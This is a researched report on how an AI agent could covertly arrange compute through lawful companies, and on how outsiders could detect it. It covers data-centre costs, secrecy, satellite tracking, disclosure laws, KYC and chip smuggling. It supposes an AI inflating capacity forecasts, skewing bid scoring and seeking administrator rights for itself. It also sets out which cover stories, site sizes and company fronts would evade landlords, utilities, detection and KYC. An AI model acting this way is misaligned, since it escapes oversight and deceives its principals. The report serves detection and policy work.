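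Six racks would take up very little of a warehouse. Each has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold four copies of a five-terabyte model, or perhaps three with enough memory left to run them. Together, the racks could run about 18 copies, each handling many tasks at once, but they would be far too few to train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time.

Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A hall with a 2-megawatt supply would have about 1.25 megawatts for its servers, so at that rate it would cost about $55 million, including $38 million for hardware. Leasing the warehouse would avoid the cost of land and a new shell, though everything else tends to cost more per megawatt in small projects. The fit-out might take six months to a year if the building already had enough power, but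 this is a rough guess because most published timelines are for much larger sites. Waiting for a transformer could easily double that time.

| Party | What it would probably know |
|---|---|
| Landlord | The tenant's company name, and that it wants to run servers |
| Lender, if there is one | The value of the chips, and the income that is supposed to repay the loan |
| Insurer | The replacement cost, and the fire protection |
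| Building department | The electrical and mechanical plans, and the licensed contractor's name |
| Utility | The address, the 2-megawatt load, and who pays the bill |
| Design engineer | The power and heat of each rack, and so that the hall is for AI |
| Equipment suppliers | What they are delivering, and when |
| Contractor and trades | The layout, and which company pays them |
| Chip seller | The number and model of chips, and the buyer |
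| Internet provider | The size of the connection |
| Repair technicians | Which parts fail |
| Machine administrators | Which accounts run which jobs |

Some false stories would be exposed as soon as two of these parties talked to each other. If the company told its landlord that it stored furniture but asked the utility for 2 megawatts, somebody would eventually notice. But if it said that it was building a small AI hall to forecast its sales, that story would fit every fact in the table, whether or not it was true. Only the administrators could see if the machines were doing something else.

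The load would not stand out much either, since a small factory can draw 2 megawatts. A lender would probably ask the hardest questions, because it would want to know how the forecast sales would repay a loan on $38 million of hardware. A company that paid from its own funds would have to rely on its board to ask those questions.

### A campus 500 times larger

According to figures from the engineering company Bechtel, reported in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026), a 1-gigawatt campus costs roughly $15 billion to design and build, plus about $35 billion for the chips. Dedicated power generation adds over $2 billion. Construction may need more than 5,000 skilled tradespeople at its peak and around 500 professional staff on site.

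Few lenders would take on that much alone, so several usually share a large loan and hire their own lawyers and engineers to examine the project. Insurers also have to divide the risk, and they ask for detailed plans. The utility may need new power lines and plants that other customers would end up paying for if the campus never opened, so it has reason to ask who will use the electricity and for how long. Bechtel estimates that a campus this size earns about $29 million a day once it is running, and that a six-month change in the schedule can shift revenue by more than $2 billion. The project needs a customer ready to pay for the computing, and the lenders will want to see the contract.

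Large campuses also open in stages. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater would open in March 2026 and the rest by September 2027. A lender can check how busy the first phase is before releasing money for the next, which isn't possible with a small hall that opens all at once.

Even with more scrutiny, each outsider may see only part of the plan. Bermudez, summarising a talk by Bechtel's Catherine Hunt Ryan, notes that people who invest in AI infrastructure often have little understanding of the physical side, while the builders often cannot see the commercial reasons for the schedule. A lender can confirm that the tenant exists and has signed, and an engineer can confirm that the cables are thick enough. But both leave it to the tenant's own planners, who may have asked an AI, to judge whether the tenant needs a gigawatt.

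### How much of this work AI already does

AI systems already do parts of this work, mainly where there are many similar contracts or forms. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used AI with similar human control for maintenance and operations contracts, which are closer to what a data centre needs. Advanced Micro Devices, which makes AI chips, has software that can mark up confidentiality agreements on its own.

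In an early pilot, Walmart invited 100 small suppliers of things like shopping carts and fleet services to negotiate with a chatbot. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and saved 1.5% on average, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing Harvard Business Review. Pactum, which sells this kind of software, says Honeywell has since run more than 2,500 automated negotiations.

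Newer models negotiate well in simulations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain with one another over supply contracts 9,840 times, without the spending rules and human approvals that companies normally add. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

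The split of gains between buyer and seller also depended on which company made the model. The buyer got 40% of the gains on average when OpenAI's models played both sides, and 70% when Alibaba's Qwen models did. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of running a business, agents bought least from the suppliers that conceded least. Those suppliers made up 11% of the honest suppliers listed but got under 5% of the honest suppliers' sales. An AI can therefore steer money towards particular suppliers through how it bargains, without intending to.

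There is less independent evidence on the use of AI for site selection and scheduling. LandGate, a land-data company, advertises an agent that can answer a request for plots in East Texas with 500 buildable acres, 150 megawatts of power, and gas and water nearby. ThinkSet (2026), a consultancy's magazine, describes AI tools that draw up construction schedules and assign workers on large data-centre projects. It warns that these tools may not remove shortages of labour or power, and that they bring new risks of disputes.

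The best evidence on permits concerns software that checks applications. The City of Seattle (2026) tested a tool called CivCheck and found that 87% of its completeness checks and 92% of its design rule checks were accurate. CivCheck's employees loaded old applications into the system and city staff verified the results, according to the city's full report. The city concluded that coverage mattered as much as accuracy, because a single missed problem could still send an application back for another round.

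The City and County of Honolulu reports that CivCheck saved applicants 40.5 days on average, but the figure comes from the vendor and covers only 19 residential permits. A human reviewer there still makes the final decision, according to Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits* (2025). A similar tool in Los Angeles does not yet handle structural, mechanical, electrical or plumbing plans, according to Los Angeles County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026). Mechanical and electrical work makes up about four-fifths of the construction cost of an AI data centre, so a tool with those gaps would miss most of the work by cost.

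Grid operators have also started to use AI. PJM uses a tool from Google's Tapestry to help review large volumes of application data for new power plants, and is still evaluating its effect (PJM, 2026). Utility Dive reports that another company's software took 10 days to reproduce a connection study that had taken a grid operator two years by hand, with largely similar results. Faster studies help everyone in the queue, but if one AI drafts an application and another reviews it, no person may have read the whole application.

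Many of the important decisions still need a human. An officer of the company signs the lease, the loan and the grid agreement. A licensed engineer seals the drawings, licensed contractors do the electrical work, and an official issues the permit. These people are answerable for what they sign, which is valuable, but most of them vouch only for their own part. An engineer's seal on the drawings means that the transformer is safe and large enough, not that the company needs one.

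### When the AI only gives advice

An AI could therefore influence a project a great deal without signing anything, if a legitimate developer usually takes its advice. For example, it could inflate the forecast, or skew its advice when the developer asks how large the next site should be, which bids to accept and who should have access to the machines.

The AI might recommend 120 megawatts when the evidence supports 100, citing fast-growing demand. It might also suggest that maintenance software, perhaps including the AI itself, keep administrator rights on every machine to speed up repairs. If it saw the bids before deciding how much weight to give price, delivery time and energy use, it could make almost any reasonable bidder win without misstating any facts.

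Each recommendation could be right, since demand often grows, broad access speeds up repairs, and somebody has to decide how much a month's delay is worth. The people carrying out the plan would see an approved budget and a sensible explanation, but could not check the AI's reasons.

The AI might have an unauthorised plan to use the extra 20 megawatts for something else, or it might have no plan and simply tend to overestimate demand. The developer would pay for the same unneeded machines either way. Measuring current use could reveal the overestimate but not its cause.

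### Do AI advisers favour AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI advising on a purchase recommends more computing power than the buyer needs. Several experiments have tested related biases, with mixed results.

Some language models cannot identify themselves unless somebody tells them which model they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, where they asked GPT-4o to rate a proposal for security software out of seven. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, its average rating was 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, the averages were 5.60 for GPT and 5.88 for Gemini. The software was otherwise the same, so the name they gave the model must have made the difference.

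Across similar tests with job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models' ratings favoured the option that matched their supposed identity 65.6% of the time. This fell only to 64.9% in the tests that the researchers repeated with instructions to be neutral. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent and showed almost no preference for its own brand of security software when given its real name.

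The gaps were often under a quarter of a point, but a bias that small can decide between two close bids. Both models are now old, and the results do not suggest that a model wants more machines for itself, since GPT-4o favoured Gemini just as readily once it thought it was Gemini.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such bias. Four models scored plans for spending a security budget, and the researchers put each model's own name on plans that another model had written. Over 108 comparisons, the average and median changes in score were both 0.0. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the disagreement is not very surprising. A company buying AI equipment would be wise to test the model it uses.

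There is better evidence for a broader bias towards AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, put 100 requests for five recommendations each on investment, study, careers or startups to 11 models. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so these figures alone do not show a bias.

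Their salary test is more convincing. They took 495 pairs of real American jobs that were similar except that one had an AI-related title, and swapped only the titles. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated a real difference. An adviser that overestimates the value of AI jobs might also overestimate the value of AI chips, but this is an untested guess.

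A buyer cannot find out whether an AI is biased by asking it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared what models said about algorithms and human experts with which they relied on after seeing both perform, and found their biases inconsistent. The approach in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) is more useful because it changes only the name of the source on an item. A developer could do the same with bids, or remove the names.

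It could also set the scoring rules before any bids arrive. In a test with sellers on Amazon, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models differed in how they weighed price, ratings and other factors, but readily adjusted when told what to emphasise. This would help more with choosing a supplier than with deciding the number of megawatts, because a forecast has no competing bids to compare it with.

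Researchers could test an AI's capacity forecasts for bias without much difficulty. They could give it the usage records of an existing data centre, ask how much capacity to add, and compare its answer with estimates from engineers who had not seen that answer. They could then repeat the request with one change, such as whether the new machines would run the AI's own model. If the AI consistently recommended a different number of megawatts after the change, that would be the first direct evidence of this kind of bias.

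### How much lawful construction there is

Any hidden project would be surrounded by a great deal of lawful building. By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that $1.3 trillion of this was for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. The companies report these figures in different ways, some leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centres.

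Spending is also growing fast. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the companies expected to add $745 billion in 2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The $55 million warehouse hall would cost about one fifty-thousandth of the $3 trillion. Its landlord and utility would still see it, because they deal with one building at a time. But the boom would make it less remarkable to them, since contractors now regularly get requests from unfamiliar companies that want a lot of power quickly. Similarly, when a big technology company rents a hall from a developer, the builders work for the developer and may never deal with the company whose programs will run there.

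Extra capacity inside an approved campus would be even harder to notice. If an AI's advice made a 1-gigawatt campus 10% too large, the surplus would be 100 megawatts, as much capacity as 50 of the warehouse halls. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including construction, so the surplus could cost around $850 million a year, which gives the owner a good reason to check the forecast. But demand forecasts are often wrong by more than 10%, and Epoch AI's model assumes that the equipment runs at only 71% of capacity on average, so some idle machines would look normal.

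## Secrecy in data-centre siting, and what outsiders can still see

Companies planning a large data centre in the United States often keep their names from the public until officials have agreed to most of the deal, usually for commercial reasons. A landowner who knew that the buyer was one of the world's richest companies could raise the price, and a rival could learn of its expansion plans. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers talk to residents. She says that a developer typically approaches a town while still comparing sites, and does not want competing towns to know which properties it is considering. This Is Tucson reports that one company also did not want its employees to learn that it might relocate some of them. Developers also cite insider-trading rules, according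 to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, presumably because news of a huge site could move a share price.

Local opposition is another reason for secrecy. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on building data centres, the first that American voters had approved, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

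Developers mostly keep their projects secret in three ways. They have officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar them from revealing the company or its plans. They give the project a code name for people to use in emails and meetings. They also set up a special-purpose company for that single project, so that its name appears on the land and tax documents instead of the parent company's.

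Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data-centre siting. AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had an NDA. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

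### Who knew what in Tucson and Louisiana

In 2023, Pima County in Arizona signed a non-disclosure agreement about a site near Tucson, code-named Project Blue. A one-page county memo from that year identified the company behind the project as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Arizona Luminaria (2025) reports that the county agreed not to share the name even with its own personnel unless the law required it. If anyone made a public records request for the name, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to intervene. The county had to keep the secret for at least five years or until the project was complete, according to Construction Reporter's *Controversial Project Blue in Arizona Has Amazon Connection, Says Report*.

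The public heard nothing for at least two years. On June 17, 2025, the county's supervisors approved the sale of 290 acres to the developer Beale Infrastructure and rezoned the land. Amazon's involvement became public that summer, after Arizona Luminaria obtained the memo through a records request.

By December, Amazon had withdrawn because the design had changed from water to air cooling. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that Beale was confident of having a customer by the time the data centre opened. Matt Heinz, a county supervisor, did not know who the new operator would be and told KGUN 9 that finding out was "not really the role of the county" (*Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*). If an official had asked Beale who the machines were for, the honest answer might have been that nobody knew yet.

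In Louisiana, some of the people negotiating with Meta over a data centre did not know which company they were dealing with. In early February 2024, two Meta representatives met the governor, Jeff Landry, and a few others at the governor's mansion. Landry knew which company they came from, but according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025), the representatives did not tell the speaker of the state House or Villa, an official from the state's economic development agency who was trying to win the company as a customer.

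That July, commissioners in Richland Parish approved billions of dollars in tax breaks for Laidley LLC, a Delaware company whose plan was code-named Project Sucre. Moneywise, drawing on an investigation by Sherwood News, identifies Laidley as a subsidiary of Meta. The state named Meta in December 2024, when Louisiana Economic Development announced a $10 billion data centre. Meta has since committed more than $50 billion and plans five gigawatts of computing equipment there, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Even after the state named Meta, NDAs concealed how much the company would pay for electricity, Newsday reports.

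### Why a missing name is weak evidence

Many lawful data-centre projects have an unnamed buyer, so secrecy about the buyer is weak evidence of an unauthorised compute plan. In *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, stated that most data-centre proposals in the state were speculative, with no identified end user.

A rough calculation suggests that secrecy is only weak evidence that a project is unauthorised. Suppose every unauthorised project hid its customer, and 57% of lawful projects did too, in line with the four in seven under NDAs in Wisconsin. Learning that a project was secret would then multiply the odds that it was unauthorised by 1 ÷ 0.57, or 1.75. Odds of one in 100,000 would rise to about one in 57,000. With Virginia's 81%, the multiplier would be only 1.24, although that figure counts localities and the share of projects could be lower.

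Secrecy might be more informative in a small project, such as the 2-megawatt hall in a warehouse, because its tenant has less to fear from rivals and protesters. But that tenant might never negotiate with officials, so there would be no NDA to notice.

It would be more informative to learn that nobody outside the project had ever dealt with a person from the company that would use the machines. In Louisiana the governor had dealt with such a person, and in Tucson the county at least had the company's name on file.

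### Records that give a project away

Deeds often reveal the buyer. Someone who had kept quiet about Amazon's plans in Kline Township, Pennsylvania, told Spotlight PA (2026) that after the purchase went on record, "everybody knew it was Amazon anyway". But land records can lag behind construction. Fortune (2026) found work under way on new land beside Meta's Louisiana site three or four months after the land was reportedly sold, when the parish assessor still listed the previous owner.

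Outsiders can learn more about a data centre's size from its permits. It normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute, and the application lists their number and capacity. Developers often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity is a fair guide to its peak demand. It is a less reliable guide for the largest AI data centres, which increasingly have much less backup. The permit files may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

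Outsiders may not learn the size of an interconnection request, or who paid the deposit, unless a regulator gets involved. Beale and the local utility had to ask Arizona's regulator to approve Project Blue's electricity supply, and their filing disclosed a figure of 286 megawatts by 2028.

Deliveries to a data centre also leave records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' documents, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data. Governments can get these records far more easily than neighbours can.

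Outsiders also hear about data centres from construction workers, who McDonald says "tell the whole town", making a data centre "the worst kept secret ever". Workers can say what they are building even if they do not know whom they are working for.

### How Epoch AI tracks data centres

Epoch AI combines these records with satellite images in a public database. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites in news reports, company statements and social media posts, then check each one in satellite images. Cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

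The researchers then estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans to work out how much heat it can remove. They subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the computers' power use, then add cooling and power losses to get the peak power of the whole site.

At one Google building in Omaha, outside observers saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which a standard conversion puts at about 212 megawatts of cooling.

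Most outside estimates are inexact. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140. Bigger errors are possible if its researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Nobody could tell from estimates like these whether an AI's inflated forecast had made a campus 10% too large.

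As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage is best in the United States, and many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Outsiders may be able to measure a data centre well and still not know who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment and identifies Google as the owner of the chips, but marks its guess that Google DeepMind uses them as "speculative".

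Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. SynMax, which sells such surveys, flew a drone over a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. SatVu (2025), another vendor, published a thermal satellite image of a Texas bitcoin mine at 3.5-metre resolution. But bitcoin machines also give off heat, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from other kinds.

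### The size at which detection fails

Research on undeclared data centres mostly concerns governments that might break a future treaty on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what investigators could detect at data centres of different sizes, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent.

| Size | From above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on so small a building | A large, steady load, much like a factory's or a bitcoin mine's |
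| 1,000 chips, about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Similar to a hospital or cold-storage warehouse |
| 100 chips, about 100 kW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to millions of other businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten allow only about a kilowatt per chip, half the rule-of-thumb figure, which includes cooling and networking. The 2-megawatt hall therefore belongs in the middle row. It would probably go unnoticed in satellite images, and its electricity use would not identify it as a data centre.

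The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find sites below the limit. The limit also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

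Investigators can also estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster by tracing chips. In one count of 20.2 million AI chips, researchers could link 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained chips as a very loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They also expect detection to get harder, because newer chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings.

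These methods have some advantage against a plan that relies on lawful contractors. A government hiding a data centre might control the utility and the planning office, but an AI agent working through an ordinary company would have to deal with both. The utility and the planning office would then know the data centre existed, even if no satellite could find it.

### Laws that require disclosure

American lawmakers have begun trying to limit this secrecy, mostly because of worries about electricity bills, water and noise. By August 21, 2026, more than a dozen states had bills to restrict NDAs for data centres, but only Delaware's had cleared the legislature, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026).

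The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would bar state and local agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide information about data centres of 100 megawatts or more. It passed the House by 37 votes to 3 in June, and LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) lists it as enrolled, the stage before it goes to the governor.

North Dakota considered a stricter bill with no minimum size. *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 2406* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2026) would have required developers to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had not signed a forbidden NDA. Developers who broke the rule could have lost their permits. The governor and business groups opposed the bill (News From The States, 2026), and the Senate rejected it 32 to 15 on September 3 (FastDemocracy, *SB 2406*, 2026).

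Florida's 2026 law requires data centres of 50 megawatts or more to pay their own utility costs. The Miami Herald reports that lawmakers removed a ban on non-disclosure agreements after pressure from business.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers new electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more, though the state's regulator can set a lower threshold. These customers must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and tell the utility about similar requests that could lead them to drop this one. The law is meant to expose developers who apply in several places for one project, so it does not require them to disclose what the computers will do. Federal work has also focused on the grid. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system,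 mainly to settle how they connect and who pays.

| Rule | Smallest site covered | Would it cover a 2 MW hall? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware SB 312, passed by the legislature | 100 MW | No |
| Texas SB 6, in force | 75 MW | No, at the standard threshold |
| Florida SB 484, in force | 50 MW | No |
| Federal large-load proposal of 2025 | Above 20 MW | No |
| Pennsylvania order, in force | Above 25 MW for the special permit process; no minimum in the order for its NDA ban or map | Partly |
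| Pima County policy, in force | Depends on whether the county must vote | Only if it needed a vote |
| North Dakota SB 2406, rejected | None | It would have |

Pennsylvania's order comes closest to requiring data centres to disclose whose plan they serve. It forbids agencies under the governor to use NDAs for data-centre projects, and requires a public map of the proposals those agencies know about. Operating data centres must also report each year, starting by July 1, 2027, on their energy and water use. The report must state the "nature or purpose of the facility" and name the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half its capacity. This could help an investigator, but "AI computing" would presumably be accepted as a purpose, and a data centre files its first report only after it has started operating.

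The thresholds make sense for the grid, which a 2-megawatt hall hardly affects. But they work poorly for AI, because a hall that size could run several copies of a very large model.

Microsoft voluntarily pledged in March 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon and OpenAI followed in October and November. Saxena notes that these pledges do not always cover partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

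### How much should the public know?

There is a reasonable case for confidentiality early on, because many proposals come to nothing. Pennsylvania had reports of more than 100 proposed data centres in August 2026, but its environmental agency had permit applications for only 20. Publishing every enquiry would alarm people about buildings that will never be built, and would tell rivals about plans that might still change. A town that refused to keep a company's name private could also lose the project to a town that agreed.

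Confidentiality becomes harder to defend as a decision approaches. A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, told state lawmakers that the city and the developer had over two years with a project while residents had four months, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes how officials and company representatives in Boyce, Louisiana, cited a study that found negligible environmental effects, then said they would not release it, so residents could not check the claim.

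Pima County's new policy is a sensible compromise. After the dispute over Project Blue, its supervisors decided that the public must learn the end user's name before any vote. Heinz told the Arizona Daily Star that the notice period is 90 days. A developer can still compare sites in private, because it has already chosen one by the time of a vote. The policy helps less if the developer has no customer yet, as was the case with Project Blue.

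Publishing the name could also help expose an unauthorised compute plan. If an AI agent had arranged a project in a real company's name, the company's staff might read about it and realise that none of them had approved it. They would be less likely to notice a problem if the agent had persuaded their managers to sign.

### Finding the building but not the plan

Anyone can now find out where Meta's Louisiana site is, who owns it, how much Meta has committed and how many gigawatts it plans. There is no sign that an AI chose the figure of five gigawatts, but outsiders can't learn how Meta arrived at it from deeds, permits or satellite images. They would need Meta's internal forecasts and the recollections of the people who approved them. For a 2-megawatt hall in a rented warehouse, an outsider might learn only the company name on the lease.

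## Know-your-customer checks on chips, cloud services and companies

A company's name on a lease is little evidence of who is behind it. Banks and some sellers of chips and computing power use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is and sometimes what a purchase is for. Governments introduced these checks to fight money laundering and terrorism, and American officials now rely on similar ones to keep restricted chips out of China.

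Such checks would be a real obstacle for an AI agent with no company behind it. In AISI's 2025 tests of whether models could rent machines, the models struggled with identity checks, among other things. The checks would hinder an agent working inside a lawful company much less, because its colleagues can answer every question truthfully.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the company fitting out the 2-megawatt warehouse hall opens a bank account and orders about $38 million of computing hardware. The bank first inspects the applicant's passport and compares the photograph with their face, which establishes that the applicant is a real person and the one named in the passport.

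The bank then checks official records to confirm that the company exists, where it is registered and usually who its directors are. A board resolution or similar document shows that the applicant is authorized to sign for the company. If the company later fails to pay, the bank knows whom to sue.

Next the bank asks who the beneficial owner is, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. American banks generally have to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. They check the names against sanctions lists. Identifying the owner matters most for a shell company, which has little business of its own and may exist to hold assets or hide an owner's name.

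A respectable owner can still be spending someone else's money, so the source of funds needs a separate check. Accounts, tax returns or a loan agreement can show that the company earned or borrowed the money it plans to spend.

The company also states what the account or the hardware is for. The bank or seller can seldom confirm this directly, so it usually checks only whether the stated use is plausible for that company. A retailer with large sales might plausibly buy a small AI data hall to forecast demand, but a florist with one shop would not.

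Finally, the bank watches the account and investigates payments that do not match what the customer said it would do. A cloud company can also watch how many machines a customer rents and when. It usually knows much less about what the customer's programs are for, and many customers would leave if it inspected their programs. A chip seller may learn nothing more about a customer after delivering the chips.

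### Cloud services

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to check the identities of foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the companies and resellers would have needed written "Customer Identification Programs" to collect, verify and keep identifying information. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

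The proposal grew out of worries about hackers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites a presidential order of January 2021 on "malicious cyber-enabled activities". It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had proposed something similar with advanced AI in mind. Under their scheme, cloud companies would check only customers who rented enough computing power to train the most capable models, and would report risky cases to the government.

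BIS does not appear to have finished its rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Industry had objected to the rule. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) ran to about 40 pages on behalf of mostly small and medium-sized companies. A company with 20 employees needs much the same written procedures as one with 20,000, so a rule like this costs small providers more per customer.

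Even a finished rule would have missed the warehouse company if it was American, because the proposal covered foreign customers.

Later efforts have focused on China. The department does not treat renting out a chip over the internet as exporting it, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent a chip that it was barred from buying. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 to let the department regulate such rentals, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

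BIS then issued a rule without waiting for the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre with such chips therefore has to find out where its large customers and their parent companies are based. This KYC check covers only location, so it would not reveal an AI agent running a plan inside a company from Ohio or Denmark.

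### Chips

The same rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials fear that intermediaries will pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are generally exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China itself case by case since January 2026, subject to security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

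Export rules do not apply to a sale inside the United States. If the warehouse is in Texas, its owner can buy any number of racks without an export licence. A seller may still check buyers for its own reasons, such as making sure they will pay.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs for companies that sell or ship advanced chips. The signs include a buyer with little trading history, an address that does not suit the business, and a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips it ordered. The department expects sellers who notice such signs to ask questions before shipping.

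These are sensible signs of a false buyer, but probably none of them would appear if an agent carried out an unauthorised compute plan through an established company. The company would have a history and a proper address, and the power and cooling would be ready because the agent had arranged for contractors to install them.

### Chip smuggling as a test of the checks

Smuggling cases are the best available test of how well these controls work, because the smugglers had to get past real sellers to obtain chips. Prosecutors do not allege that an AI directed the smuggling in any of the cases below. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of what follows is still only alleged.

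| Case | Amount | Kind of intermediary | What was allegedly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, charged in March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | A company in Southeast Asia | Who would end up with the servers |
| San Gabriel, California, charged in October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | The defendant's technology company, shipping through third countries | The shipping papers |
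| Houston, announced in December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips | Buyers in the middle and an American warehouse | The goods' labels and destination |
| Tampa, announced in November 2025 | 400 older chips, with later shipments stopped | A company registered as an estate agency | The buyer's business |

The Super Micro case is the largest and most discouraging. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two others linked to the company. The three allegedly sold servers to a Southeast Asian company and arranged for them to go on to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts.

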